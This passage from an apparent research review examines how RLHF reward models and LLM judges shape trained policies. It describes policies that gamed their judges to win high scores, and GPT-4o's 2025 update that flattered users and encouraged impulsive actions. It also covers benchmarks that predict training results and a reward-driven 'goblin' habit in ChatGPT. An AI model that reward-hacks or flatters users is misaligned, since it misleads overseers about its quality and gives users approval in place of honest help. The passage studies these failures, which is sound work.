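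The distinction between label bias and evaluator deviation helps explain these results. The judges that scored immediately deviated from gpt-oss-120b on unfamiliar answers, and the policies trained against them exploited those deviations. The judges that had imitated its reasoning probably deviated less, so their policies instead exploited faults in gpt-oss-120b itself, which had supplied the labels. Human annotators have different faults, so this does not show that a policy could mislead people as easily.

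Liu and colleagues also tested the original Qwen3 4B as a reasoning judge, without fine-tuning. Policies trained with this judge soon received high scores from it but improved only a little according to gpt-oss-120b. This is a fairly direct comparison of a generalist judge with a fine-tuned evaluator built on the same model. Fine-tuning made the judge a much better source of reward as measured by gpt-oss-120b, but it is doubtful that it led to more useful answers, because at least one of the high-scoring policies had earned its score by exploitation.

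### Which tests predict the result of training

Training a policy with every candidate evaluator is expensive, so developers need a cheaper test that predicts how well the trained policy will perform. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for one in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* while developing Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the source of two of the calibration tests used earlier. They used nine reward models to choose preferred and rejected answers to the same 8,000 questions, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices. Chatbot Arena users compared the trained models without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes.

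The best trained model was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama, so it should win about 55% of their contests. Four of the nine trained models were rated between 1172 and 1176, so their reward models had produced no measurable improvement. One of those four was trained with an earlier release of the Skywork reward model used in *AIR*. The generalist judge may therefore have won in that study because that particular reward model provides a weak training signal.

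Accuracy on individual human choices predicted these ratings best. Its predictions improved, with a correlation of up to 0.80, when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to each reward model's worst categories, such as mathematics or difficult questions. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole chatbots had almost no predictive value, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. With nine reward models and many possible measures, some of the best correlations could be due to chance.

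The final ratings also came from human votes, so they include the voters' biases. A reward model that shared the voters' taste for a certain style could score well on PPE's human choices and train a policy that voters rate highly, without improving its answers. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, accuracy on human choices predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on questions with known answers predicted them as well as before.

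Newer tests show that how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts results depends on how developers use the reward. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, as measured by standard benchmarks. The correlation was much weaker in reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring models produced worse policies, but above a moderate score, higher scores brought little gain.

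Several of the highest-scoring reward models also failed to improve the policy because they had started from a different version of Llama. Performance dropped when the questions used to train the reward model differed from those used to train the policy. A reward model's errors therefore depend partly on which model's answers it scores, and a public benchmark cannot test it on the answers a particular policy will write. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a successful reward model's training recipe instead of using the finished model.

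Other work also finds that benchmark scores are a limited guide to training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three tests of how well reward models suit individual users. Its own test predicted training results best, but its rank correlation with them was only 0.37; the other two had correlations of 0.14 and 0.03. For generative judges, *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy alone predicted the trained policies' performance poorly. A score that also took the judges' rationales into account correlated at 0.947 with performance on one dataset, HelpSteer3. A judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason may reward other answers for the same reason when the policy's answers change.

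An accurate judge can also give a policy too little information. Some reinforcement learning methods generate several answers to a question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If the judge gives every answer a 7, the policy learns nothing from that question. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge gives the same reward to two answers, and to a whole group. A bias can indirectly make this worse if the scores within a group differ only because of an irrelevant feature.

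### Two cases from deployed models

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several modifications that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

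The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. If users reward agreement, their approval cannot be used to detect that a model has become too agreeable, just as accuracy against annotators' choices cannot be used to detect label bias.

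The episode is good evidence that rewards based on human approval can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product, and that the balance between rewards matters. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with and without the user ratings, so their separate effect is unknown. Thumbs-up ratings also differ from the preference labels behind most reward models, because users rate one answer instead of comparing two, and they judge their own conversations, where Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias. OpenAI does not explain how it produced the main reward signal. If that signal came partly from human preferences, then one preference-based reward encouraged sycophancy while another restrained it.

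OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to one training reward. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage that personality tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task. OpenAI does not specify whether the reward came from a prompted judge or a fine-tuned evaluator.

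The rewarded habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in answers written with them. OpenAI then found many answers mentioning the creatures in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5, so one model's habit had entered the next model's training data. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality.
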